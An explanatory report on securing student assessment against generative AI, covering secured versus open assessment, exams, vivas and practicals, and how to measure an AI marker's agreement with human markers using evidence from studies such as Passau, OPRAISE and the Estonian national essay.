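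The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a short guide to the model, calls it "deliberately binary". The model does not let staff limit AI in unsupervised work to certain uses, such as correcting grammar, because they usually cannot tell whether students kept to the limit. At the University of Bath, which has adopted a similar model, staff must design open assessments on the assumption that students will use AI, according to the Office for Students.

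Universities disagree about what counts as secure assessment. The Australian Catholic University's *Core principles* adapts Sydney's model but allows supervision online or through software. Sydney requires students to attend in person, and its guide lists online oral exams among the formats at risk from AI. Sydney's version is more secure, but it is harder for students who live far from campus or cannot easily travel.

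### Rules about AI and changes to the task

Many institutions have instead given each assignment a label that tells students how much AI they may use. The best-known set of labels is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh published in 2024. A later revision has these five levels:

| Level | What students may do |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Work without AI, in controlled conditions |
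| 2. AI planning | Use AI for early stages such as brainstorming and outlining |
| 3. AI collaboration | Use AI to help draft and revise, while judging and changing what it produces |
| 4. Full AI | Use AI for any part of the task, under their own direction |
| 5. AI exploration | Use AI to attempt new kinds of work, often designed with the teacher |

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue in *Talk is cheap* that labels like these do not make a mark better evidence of what a student can do. They distinguish "discursive" changes, which alter only what staff tell students, from "structural" changes, which alter the task itself. If a teacher labels a take-home essay "Level 2", a student can still have a chatbot write all of it without the teacher being able to tell. Having students write part of the essay in class, or discuss their drafts with a tutor, is a structural change because it alters what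 they have to do to get the mark. Liu also helped develop Sydney's two-lane model.

A University of Sydney slide presentation makes the same point with an invented newspaper story about an engineering disaster that injures six people. In the story, the chief engineer had used AI to complete university assessments. A spokesperson explains that the project was an "orange 'level 2' assignment", in which students could use AI only for editing.

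Unenforceable rules still affect what some students do. Those who obey them may get lower marks than classmates who don't. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study of students' experiences, finds that the burden of AI policies that do not work in practice "fall[s] hardest on the most conscientious students". Rules also let a university act against a student who admits breaking them. But a university cannot rely on them to claim that everyone in the class worked unaided, as the many flagged essays in Isley and colleagues' admissions study suggest.

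In *How (not) to use the AI Assessment Scale* (2025), Perkins, Roe and Furze reply that their scale is a tool for designing assessments and for talking to students about appropriate uses of AI, and that they never meant it as a security measure. They accept that "No AI" needs supervision. They also dropped the original scale's traffic-light colours, which had encouraged teachers to read the levels as permissions and bans. On this view, a teacher who chooses Level 2 should redesign the task so that students learn to plan with AI, instead of attaching the label to an old essay question.

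This reply concedes most of what Corbin and colleagues say about marks. The remaining disagreement is over whether the middle levels are useful in unsupervised work. They can be useful as advice, since a student who wants to learn to write an argument benefits from knowing that AI should help only with the plan. But an employer cannot tell from the level set for a task how the student worked.

A pilot at British University Vietnam, where some of the scale's authors worked, is often cited as evidence for the scale. After the university adopted it, misconduct cases involving AI fell, average attainment rose by 5.9% and module pass rates rose by 33.3%. The pilot had no comparison group. All three changes could also have happened without students learning more, because allowing more AI leaves fewer ways to break the rules and students who use AI tend to hand in better work.

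Changing the task does not help if students can fake the new part too. Some teachers ask for a record of how students used AI and why they accepted or rejected its suggestions. But the Times Higher Education opinion article *To respond to AI* points out that a chatbot can easily write this record. The record is better evidence if someone watches the student make it or questions them about it afterwards.

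### The Office for Students report and its critics

In November 2026, the Office for Students (the English regulator) and Advance HE concluded that assessments designed to prevent AI use "will often be the most effective". They also supported assessments that include AI in realistic ways, provided that staff design them carefully enough for the marks to remain valid. Between June and September, they had spoken to students and staff from over 120 institutions and found that students are often unclear about what AI use their courses allow.

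These conversations are good evidence of confusion and worry. Some students told the researchers that they felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the surest way to get a good grade. But the research did not compare the results of secured and open assessments, so the preference for secured assessment depends mostly on the argument that nobody can police unsupervised work. The blind tests at Reading and elsewhere support that argument.

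Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026). Coate thinks such exams test students' skills poorly. Woon's *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that universities had been moving away from traditional exams partly for this reason, since critics argue that exams often measure skill at taking tests. Universities including Oxford and Cambridge also wanted to narrow gaps in results between groups of students.

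Part of the criticism targets newspaper headlines. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects to The Guardian's summary that universities "should return to traditional exams". Rust notes that the word "traditional" appears only once in the report, where it refers to a list of secure formats at the University of Melbourne, and that exams need not take the old form. Rust's reading is more accurate, and it leaves universities free to keep coursework for learning.

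McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, agrees with the conclusions but finds them fairly obvious. McVitty argues that most universities already know they have a problem and are trying to solve it with little money and no plan to follow, so they need to know how to change their assessments more than they need to hear that they should.

In *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, the e-Assessment Association, a body for people who work in digital assessment, responds to a report that called for an end to unsupervised remote exams. The association agrees that an unenforceable ban on AI is not credible, but rejects in-person exams as the norm. Many of its members work on digital exams, so they have an interest in this position. Still, students can type their answers under supervision, which would help the many who now rarely write by hand.

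### Written coursework in schools

Ofqual's position on written coursework in England has hardened during 2026. In March, its head, Ian Bauckham, asked exam boards to strengthen their controls. By April he was saying that scrapping extended writing was "never off the table" and might be right in some cases (Booth, 2026, *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*). In July he promised "far, far more scrutiny" of any written coursework in new and reformed qualifications for 16- to 18-year-olds (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). The first of the new qualifications, V levels, start in 2027.

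If AI raises a student's mark for the A-level history essay by 20 percentage points, the overall result rises by four points, which can be enough to change a grade. But the essay is also the part of the course in which students choose sources and develop an argument over weeks, which an exam cannot replace. A board could keep the essay and have students write the final version under supervision from their own notes. Teachers would then need to check the notes, since a student could otherwise reproduce a memorised or hidden AI draft.

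### Supervised examinations

A supervised exam shows what students can recall, work out and write in a few hours. It is the cheapest way to make sure a large class does its own work because three invigilators can watch 100 students at once, although they now have to look out for smart glasses. The results can differ sharply from those of unsupervised work, as in Ansari's example, where failures jumped.

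Anxious students tend to get lower marks in exams. But Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022) studied 309 medical students preparing for a final state examination in Germany and found that anxiety did not predict their results once the researchers accounted for what the students knew beforehand. The more anxious students had learned less during their preparation. This suggests that support with revision may help anxious students more than softer exam conditions, though their distress is still real. Students who reach a final medical examination have also already coped with many exams, so they may not be typical.

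Time limits can be a greater obstacle for students who read, write or process information slowly. Universities usually offer extra time, a separate room or a computer, but only about 38% of disabled students report having the support and adjustments they need, according to HEPI's *Beyond reasonable adjustments*. To get help, students often have to obtain a diagnosis, sometimes at their own expense, and then explain their needs to several offices. A university that adds exams without improving this system will disadvantage more disabled students. Where an exam isn't meant to test speed, the university can also give everyone three hours for a two-hour paper.

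### Oral examinations

An oral examination, or viva, is a good way to check whether a student understands a project written at home, because the examiner can follow up a vague answer, or change an assumption and see whether the student can adapt. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) randomly assigned 99 first-year biology students to answer the same questions orally or in writing. The students who answered orally got higher marks. No particular group seemed to be at a disadvantage, but a study of this size could easily have missed a disadvantage for a small group, such as students who stammer. Students tended to be more nervous about the oral exam, although many thought it more useful.

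About one adult in a hundred stammers. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that oral exams often mark down students who stammer for how they speak. Many rubrics reward "confident delivery" or prompt answers, and an examiner may mistake a silent block for ignorance. Hurst says 25% more time relieves neither the block nor the pressure, while excusing students from the exam denies them practice. Unless speaking is part of what the course teaches, universities should remove fluency from the rubric, which is free. Hurst also suggests a pre-recorded video followed by written questions. This would be easier for the student but much less secure, because AI can imitate videos with a student's own face and voice, according to Sydney's guide. A private conversation in person, with some questions supplied in advance and no penalty for pauses, would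 be more secure.

British universities must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students under the Equality Act 2010, and must plan for them before introducing a new rule, as Morgan (2026) explains in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*. The duty applies to the method of assessing a genuine competence standard, but not to the standard itself. In a case brought after the death of a student, Natasha Abrahart, the University of Bristol argued that its oral assessments in physics were themselves a competence standard. The County Court disagreed, and the High Court upheld that finding in 2024. A department that introduces vivas to stop AI cheating therefore needs to ask whether students have to speak to demonstrate the learning outcome, or could demonstrate it securely in another way.

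Oral exams also take far more staff time than written ones. If each student has a 30-minute slot with two examiners, 100 students require 100 staff hours. An AI voice agent could save most of this time. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos used one at New York University to examine 36 students on their projects and on cases from the course. They had noticed that some students who submitted polished work could not explain it in class. The exams lasted 25 minutes on average, and the software cost about $15 in total, including the marking.

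About 70% of the students who gave feedback agreed that the exam tested their real understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it. The agent sometimes asked several questions at once, and students found its voice severe, but better instructions can fix such faults. A harder problem is that students took the exam remotely, so someone had to make sure another AI was not supplying the answers. A supervised room would solve this but bring back some of the staff cost.

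### Observed practical work

Watching a student perform a practical task, such as examining a patient or mixing a solution, is the most direct evidence that the student can do it. Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between timed stations and an examiner at each one scores a different task. With 12 stations of ten minutes each, 12 examiners spend two hours assessing 12 students, or two staff hours per student, excluding the time of the actors who play patients.

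Even then, one set of stations may not be enough. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011) pooled studies of these examinations and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations, where 1 would mean that students' scores were completely consistent from one station to another. Examinations with more stations were more reliable. A single observed task is therefore weak evidence of a student's general skill, even if nobody doubts who performed it.

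Disabled students may need adjustments to the equipment or the room. Morgan accepts that examiners sometimes have to see a skill performed live, so a written answer cannot always replace the practical task. A student with hearing loss could still use an amplified stethoscope, because the course tests whether they can interpret the sounds.

### An example: securing a three-year degree

Suppose a history degree has 100 students a year and 36 assignments over three years. The department secures two assignments in each year and leaves the other 30 open to AI. The table counts only the staff time for supervising or questioning students, because the department already has to mark the work. Each exam has three invigilators, who also need an hour to set up and collect scripts.

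| Year | Secured point | What students show unaided | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-hour exam on unseen documents | Interpreting sources | 9 |
| 1 | Two-hour essay | Arguing from evidence | 9 |
| 2 | Two-hour exam on conflicting historians | Judging interpretations | 9 |
| 2 | 20-minute conversation about an essay, one examiner | Explaining their own research | 33 |
| 3 | Three-hour exam | All the written skills, at final-year level | 12 |
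| 3 | 30-minute dissertation viva, two examiners | Defending a long project | 100 |

The plan takes a total of 172 hours for each year group over the whole degree. Replacing all 36 assignments with two-hour exams would take 324 hours, and following each assignment with a 20-minute conversation would take about 1,200. The plan's main advantage, though, is that students can still do long projects. They also have a conversation in the second year, so the dissertation viva isn't their first oral exam. The department would need to add time for separate rooms, other adjustments and resits.

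The department also has to decide how the secured marks count. If they make up 30% of the final mark, a student who scores 35 on them and 70 on open work gets 59.5 overall, even though 35 is normally a fail. Students should therefore have to pass the secured points separately, with a chance to resit. Among those who pass, the ranking would still depend mostly on open work. A student with 40 on secured work and 70 on open work would get 61, usually enough for an upper second-class degree. Weighting the secured points at 60% would lower that mark to 52. Alternatively, the university could print the two marks separately, so that an employer could see how well the student did with and without AI available.

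## Measuring how well an AI marker agrees with human markers

Under the history department's plan, a year group of 100 students writes 400 exam scripts over three years, and the department might want an AI marker to help with them. It should first test the AI on its own students' work, because it cannot tell in advance which questions the AI will mark well. Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked short answers, and found that how hard a question was for human experts to mark had no detectable effect on how well the models marked it. Some of the questions that were easiest for people to mark were the hardest for the models.

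### Setting up the test

The test scripts should come from the same course and contain the same kinds of question that the AI will mark later. At least two people should mark each script without seeing the AI's mark or each other's. With only one human mark per script, the department can't tell whether the AI or the human is wrong when they disagree, and it can't measure how closely its own markers agree.

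Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three language models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each assignment had a single final mark, so they judged the AI against older studies. Correlations between human markers in those studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, which is too wide a range to be much of a standard.

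Corsi and colleagues' handling of prompts is a better example to follow. They wrote 27 versions of the prompt, which differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of grades, and how they told the model to arrive at a mark. They chose the best version for each model using 153 assignments, then used it unchanged on the other 608 and reported the results from those. Without this split the results would look too good, because the prompt that does best on a set of scripts probably does so partly by luck. They also had each model mark 165 assignments five times to check whether the marks changed. Agreement with human marks varied considerably between the three universities, so a test at one cannot replace a test at another. A new prompt or a new version of the model also needs a new test.

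A random sample of scripts gives a fair estimate of overall agreement but contains few very strong or very weak ones. The department can add more of these, as long as it leaves them out of the overall figures. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) examined the AI marker that New Zealand uses for a national writing test. Their data were chosen to include many difficult scripts, such as those the AI had marked with low confidence. This is a good way to find faults, but they warn that their figures do not describe performance across all scripts, and they suggest adding a random sample.

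The department should also check whether the AI is harsher than human markers on some groups of students. In New Zealand, the AI's scores matched the human ones exactly 80.7% of the time for Māori students and 79.1% of the time for others. The average gap between AI and human scores was also similar across groups. But comparing average gaps can mislead when groups differ in the quality of their work. If an AI gives all weak essays too many marks, and second-language writers hand in more weak essays, it will appear to favour those writers even though it marks equally weak essays alike. Ofqual's Williamson describes a check that avoids this problem by comparing students from different groups whose work human markers judged equally good.

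### The main measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of scripts to which the AI and the human marker give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it treats a one-mark difference the same as a ten-mark difference.

The average mark difference is the AI's average mark minus the human average. It shows whether the AI is generous or severe overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. An AI that gives half the class five marks too many and the other half five too few has an average difference of zero.

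Rank correlation measures how closely the AI's ordering of the scripts matches the human marker's. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, point out that a correlation can be high even when the AI's marks are consistently too high. If the AI gives every script ten marks more than the human did, the rank correlation is 1 but exact agreement is zero.

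Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the most common measure in research on essay marking. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones and corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

QWK weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two marks, so a difference of one mark counts as 1, two as 4 and three as 9. The disagreement expected by chance is what would result if the AI gave each mark as often as it actually did, but to scripts picked at random. A QWK of 1 means all the marks match, and 0 means the AI did no better than chance.

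### An example with 100 essays

Suppose human markers sort 100 essays into three bands, and an AI marker then sorts the same essays:

| Human band | AI: bottom | AI: middle | AI: top | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Middle | 2 | 56 | 2 | 60 |
| Top | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

The AI agrees with the human markers on 8 + 56 + 8 = 72 essays, so exact agreement is 72%. It is one band off on each of the other 28, so the observed weighted disagreement is 28.

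The chance figure is the total the AI would get if it placed essays at random while still putting 10% in the bottom band, 80% in the middle and 10% at the top. Of the 20 bottom essays, 16 would land in the middle band and 2 in the top. Of the 20 top essays, 16 would land in the middle band and 2 in the bottom. Of the 60 middle essays, 6 would move up and 6 down. That makes 44 misses by one band, which count 1 each, and 4 misses by two bands, which count 4 each. The total is 60, so QWK is 1 − 28/60 = 0.53.

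The 72% exact agreement in the example is only 12 percentage points higher than an AI would reach by putting every essay in the middle band, and that AI would have a QWK of 0. The average difference in the example is zero because the AI marked 14 essays one band higher than the human marker did and 14 one band lower. The rank correlation is 0.57.

The AI placed only 16 of the 40 strongest and weakest essays (40%) correctly, which none of these figures shows directly. It gives marks too close to the middle, so strong work is marked too low and weak work too high, a fault called central tendency bias. The department can find it by calculating exact agreement separately for each band. With only 40 essays at the two ends, the true rate for such essays could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%, so extra scripts from both ends are useful.

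### Acceptance thresholds and what they miss

The best-known thresholds come from David Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). (This is a different Williamson from the one who wrote Ofqual's paper.) Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that all three are widely used:

| Measure | Threshold |
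|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between AI and human marks | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with the QWK between two human markers | Less than 0.10 |
| Average mark difference | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |

The first threshold is 0.70 because an AI whose marks correlate with human marks at that level accounts for about half of the variation in the human marks (0.70 squared is 0.49). The second prevents an AI with a QWK of 0.72 from replacing a human marker where two people would agree at 0.90. Under the third, if marks have a standard deviation of 10, the AI's average must be within 1.5 marks of the human average.

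Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed these thresholds for an AI that checks human marks or contributes to a result alongside them, and suggested that an AI marking alone might need stricter ones. In later guidelines, ETS set no single threshold and asked each examination body to justify its own.

The AI in the example fails the first test, but a somewhat better one could pass all three and still serve strong and weak students badly. Suppose it places all 60 middle essays and 11 of the 20 at each end correctly, and puts the rest in the middle band. QWK is then 1 − 18/62 = 0.71, and the average difference is zero. If two human markers agree at 0.80, the AI's QWK is only 0.09 lower. But the AI has put 18 of the 40 strongest and weakest essays, or 45%, in the wrong band.

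Something similar happened in New Zealand. On one question, the AI's scores for the structure of students' writing had a QWK of 0.79 and an average difference of 0.06 standard deviations. But of the 775 scripts that human markers gave the top score for structure, the AI gave it to only 359 (46%).

Some of that shortfall may come from the human marks. A top score may reflect a generous marker rather than an outstanding script, and a second person would often mark the script lower too. If two people have marked each script independently, the department can take the scripts that marker A scored highest and compare the marks that marker B and the AI gave them. The AI's marks are evidence of central tendency bias only if they fall further below A's than B's do.

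A fixed QWK threshold also means different things in different exams. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give the example of an AI marker that decides whether essays pass or fail and is right 80% of the time. With only two possible marks, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa, which is 0.60 if half the essays deserve to pass and 0.49 if 80% do. QWK also tends to rise when the scale has more marks. In New Zealand, the AI and human markers gave the same score 79.6% of the time on individual criteria marked from 0 to 4, and QWK averaged 0.76. For the total out of 16, exact agreement fell to 40.1% but QWK rose to 0.87. These results are consistent, since 84.5% of the totals were within one mark, but someone who saw only the QWK might think that most students got the same total from the AI as from a person.

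An AI marker can agree well with human markers on each criterion and still barely distinguish between the criteria. New Zealand's human markers often gave a script different scores for content, language and structure, and the correlations between these scores were 0.61 to 0.63. The AI's scores for the same three criteria correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so it came close to giving one overall score three times. The total may still be about right, but a student learns little from the separate scores about whether to work on language or structure.

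### How human disagreement limits agreement with AI

All these measures treat the human mark as the standard, although competent markers often disagree. To account for this, measurement theory divides each mark into a true score and an error. The true score is the average mark that a very large number of qualified markers would give the script, and the error is the difference between one marker's mark and that average.

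Even an AI that always gave the true score would not match human marks perfectly, because human marks contain errors. If the errors are random, the AI's correlation with one person's marks cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two people's marks. Where two markers correlate at 0.50, a perfect AI would reach only 0.71. Its QWK could not be higher, so it might fail to meet a threshold of 0.70. Where two markers correlate at 0.90, the limit is 0.95, and an AI at 0.70 is well below it.

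Testers can raise the limit by comparing the AI with the average of two human marks, since some of the errors cancel out. But this can make the AI look better than a human marker when it is not. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated what QWK a perfect AI would reach against such an average, and what an AI with the same amount of error as one person would reach. The table gives the results for two public collections of essays, along with the QWK of a standard AI marker based on BERT, an older language model, which Uto trained on human-marked essays:

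| Average QWK | General essays (ASAP) | Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) |
|---|---|---|
| One human marker against another | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BERT marker against the average of two | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| AI as accurate as one person, against the average of two | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Perfect AI, against the average of two | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On the learners' essays, the BERT marker's agreement with the average human mark was 0.54, while another person would be expected to reach 0.58 against the same average. A developer might still advertise the BERT marker as better than human, because agreement between two people was only 0.50. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a test on two computer-science exams, shows the same effect in marks. On one exam, with a 35-point scale, an AI marker was 1.84 points away from the average of two graders but 2.35 points away from each of them. To apply the second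 threshold fairly, the department should therefore compare both the AI and marker B with marker A.

Uto's limits assume that markers make independent errors, so they do not hold if fluent prose sways all the markers in the same way. Williamson explains that two people differ because of their individual habits, while an AI may also differ systematically from all the human markers. In a large exam with many markers, one person's severity affects only the scripts they mark, but a fault in the AI can affect every student who writes in a certain style.

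Casabianca and colleagues study a measure designed to remove human error from the comparison. It estimates how much better the AI's marks predict the true scores than giving every script the average mark would. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. For one test question they mention, the QWK was 0.86 and the average difference was 0.01, but the value on this measure was only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same responses, so they may come from different samples. The measure has no accepted threshold yet, and it can only be calculated if some responses have more than one human mark.

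### The Passau study

Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025) at the University of Passau in Germany compared GPT-4 with human examiners without treating any person's marks as correct. In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, they measured how well three human examiners agreed, then replaced each of them in turn with GPT-4. If agreement falls after the swap, GPT-4 is probably a worse examiner than the person it replaced, and if agreement rises, it is probably better. A test that takes the human mark as correct cannot show that the AI is better, because it counts every difference as the AI's mistake.

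The examiners were student assistants who had done very well in the macroeconomics course they were marking. They and GPT-4 received the same instructions and sample solutions for six questions, each with ten sets of five short answers. They first ranked the answers in each set from best to worst, then gave each answer points.

GPT-4 did as well as the assistants at ranking. The average QWK was 0.687 between two assistants and 0.691 between GPT-4 and an assistant. If the assistants' errors were random, a perfect examiner would have reached about 0.83 with an assistant, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as one assistant.

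When awarding points, GPT-4 agreed with the assistants slightly less than they agreed with one another. The correlations were 0.812 and 0.847, a difference that chance would not easily explain. When GPT-4 marked one answer at a time instead of five together, its correlation with the assistants rose to 0.842, and the difference was no longer clear.

The correlations don't show how generous GPT-4 was. When it marked five answers together, it gave 1.81 points on average, while the assistants' averages ranged from 1.23 to 1.35. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, well over the threshold of 0.15. GPT-4 was also more generous to long answers, giving the shorter half of the answers 0.39 points more than the assistants did and the longer half 0.65 points more. Marking one answer at a time reduced these gaps to 0.13 and 0.29. Telling GPT-4 to ignore length made almost no difference,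 but having it first check for each point in the sample solution halved the bias. Ranking answers avoids the problem of generosity, because an examiner cannot put every answer first.

Al Zubaer and colleagues also mixed in 39 answers written by an earlier GPT model and found no clear sign that GPT-4 favoured them, though a modest bias would be hard to detect with so few. Each question had one correct solution, so the results may not apply to work such as history essays. GPT-4 is also now obsolete. According to a university press release, *Passau study shows* (Haimerl, 2025), the team concluded that AI could serve as a critical second examiner but could not yet replace people.

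The swap is a fairer test than treating one person's marks as correct, but it still assumes that examiners who agree are more likely to be right. The three assistants had all passed the same course. If it had taught them an oversimplified version of a theory, an AI that shared the mistake would have agreed with them more than one that recognised a better answer. A department can look for such cases by having a senior examiner read the scripts on which the AI disagrees with both human markers, without telling the examiner which marks came from the AI.

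## What studies of AI marking have found

The Passau study used short answers to questions with one correct solution, but many courses rely on long essays, which are harder to mark. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2026), a review of 42 studies, concludes that language models often match human markers on short answers but struggle with long or subjective work. It counts 11 cases in which AI did worse than people and 12 in which it did about as well. Its count gives a small pilot the same weight as a large trial. Most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, because the reviewers searched for papers in March 2025. Several larger studies from 2026 show more clearly where AI marking goes wrong.

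### The OPRAISE study of psychology essays

The psychology assignments on which Corsi and colleagues tested their prompts belong to OPRAISE, a project led from Cambridge that published its findings in May 2026. According to OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 pieces of work from 50 modules. They had submitted them between 2022 and 2025 as coursework, open-book exams or supervised exams. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. After choosing the best of 27 prompts for each model, the researchers averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. They then compared this combined mark with the official one:

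| University | Same degree class as the human mark | QWK | Average gap in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 0.61 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 0.42 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 0.33 | 8.3 |

A First is a mark of 70 or more, an upper second is 60 to 69, and the lower classes follow in steps of ten. About 36% of the assignments at Manchester Metropolitan had a human mark in the 60s, so the AI matched the human class no more often than a marker who gave every assignment an upper second without reading it. At Cambridge, giving everyone an upper second would have matched the human class 53% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the AI did.

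The average of the three models' marks was not clearly better than the best single model's marks at any of the universities. Averaging should cancel out errors that differ from model to model, but Corsi and colleagues explain that these models often erred in the same direction. All three marked too high, or all three too low, on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Agreement between models therefore does not prove that a mark is right.

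Some of these shared errors may be human errors. If a harsh marker gave 58 to an essay that most examiners would put at 65, three good AI markers would all seem too generous. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the study cannot distinguish AI errors from human ones.

When the researchers resubmitted a sample of essays, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. All three models agreed on the degree class for only 56% of submissions, although at least two agreed on nearly all.

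OPRAISE also compared feedback from human markers, who wrote 100 to 200 words on average, with feedback from AI, which wrote three to eight times as much. The researchers showed examples to 25 staff and students in nine focus groups. Participants found it hard to tell human comments from AI comments of the same length, and they disagreed about which were better. They were less willing to accept variation between AI marks than between human ones, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. There were too few participants to show how common these concerns are.

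The marking results are limited to one subject and to students who chose to take part. Each student contributed about six pieces of work on average, so the 761 essays are less varied than if each had a different author. Some of the take-home work may contain AI-generated text. The researchers left out Google's larger models because of its usage limits, and newer models have since replaced all three that they tested.

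### Similar marks for strong and weak work

All the OPRAISE models had central tendency bias, giving marks that clustered around 61. They did well on work that human markers had given 60 to 64, where the combined mark was on average less than two marks too low. But when the human marks for two assignments differed by ten, the AI marks differed by only about three.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 marked 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. Each model was tested in four set-ups: with only the rubric, with the rubric but all the essays in one long chat, after seeing human marks, and after seeing human marks and comments. In seven of the eight set-ups, the AI's average was higher than the human average, by up to 7.3 marks. In the eighth, GPT-5.1 with only the rubric, it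 was 3.6 marks lower. How far the AI's average differed from the human average therefore depended on how the researchers used the AI, but its marks bunched together in every set-up.

A third test used 1,000 essays by American school students, which human markers had scored from 1 to 6. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave them to 18 open-weight models, which a school can download and run without sending students' work to an outside company. The table compares the results at the two ends of the scale:

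| Study | Weak work: human mark | Weak work: AI mark | Strong work: human mark | Strong work: AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | Below 50 | 11.6 higher on average | 70 or above | 11.9 lower on average |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 | About 66 | 80 | About 67 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 1 out of 6 | 2.2 on average | 6 out of 6 | 4.0 on average |

The figures for Kay and colleagues come from a trend line through all their results. They suggest that ChatGPT barely distinguished a very good essay from a poor one. Even so, the title of Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* is too broad for a study of 50 essays and two versions of ChatGPT.

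Errors in the human marks explain part of this pattern, since an essay that got 80 may have had a generous marker. The effect is probably largest in Kay and colleagues' study, because they picked extra essays from both ends of the scale and each essay had only one human marker. But human error probably doesn't explain all of the pattern. In the studies that Corsi and colleagues use as a benchmark, correlations between two psychology markers were 0.47 or higher in compulsory units, though lower in some optional ones. With a correlation of 0.47, two essays that a human marked ten marks apart would have true scores 4.7 marks apart on average, still more than the three marks that separated them in the AI marking.

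The bias is also hard to remove. Telling the models how marks are usually distributed made Claude and Gemini about half a mark more accurate, but did not help GPT-5.4. Adding a warning against bunching helped none of the three and made Claude worse. Corsi and colleagues also tried correcting the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 to every Claude mark cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7, because Claude had been too harsh overall. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread improved QWK but raised the average error to 7.6, because it stretched the mistakes too.

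### Whether AI markers reward style and length

OPRAISE found that AI marks were higher for essays that were longer and had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary and more linking words. Human marks had little connection with any of these. Of 33 measurements of the writing, 20 correlated reliably with the combined AI mark and five with the human mark. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), describes this as rewarding "style over substance".

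That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The effects were small to medium in size, and an average of three models contains less random error than one human mark, which makes such correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, the AI marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with only 14 of the 33 measurements. Students who have read widely may also use more varied vocabulary, so a marker who rewards wide reading could appear to be rewarding vocabulary. A better test would be to rewrite essays in plainer language without changing the argument, and check whether the AI gives them lower marks.

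The result for length was the opposite with the American school essays, where the correlation between score and length was 0.73 for human markers and 0.42 for the typical model. The models were too generous to short essays and too harsh on long ones. University essays usually have a word limit, so length may be a weaker sign of quality there than in school essays, where a student who writes more has often developed the argument further. Neither result shows whether the human markers or the models gave length the right weight.

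Rangel and Davalos also tried marking the essays by length alone. They used 100 human-scored essays to set the word count for each score, then applied these cut-offs to the rest. This reached a QWK of 0.69, while the best of the 18 models reached 0.60 without using the scored essays. Ellis Page's program of the 1960s used a similar shortcut. When word counts alone can match human scores this closely, an AI marker's agreement with those scores is weak evidence that it understands an argument, so anyone testing one should report how well length alone would have done.

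Combining length with the scores of the three best models raised QWK to 0.76, about the level of agreement between two human markers (0.745). Rangel and Davalos conclude that the models' main problem is how they use the scale, not a lack of ability. But when they corrected for this without adding length, QWK reached only 0.62. Most of the improvement therefore came from length, which they advise against using for decisions that matter to students.

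### The Estonian national essay

Estonia has a practical reason to want help marking the national essays students write at the end of upper secondary school. Two experts mark each essay, and a third reads it if their marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reader, and 60% of the 96 appeals ended in a higher mark.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested AI markers on 781 grade 9 essays and 764 grade 12 essays from a trial of the digital exam. Each essay also had two human markers. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth up to three points. The researchers sent every essay to the model nine times, once per criterion, so that the score for one could not influence another.

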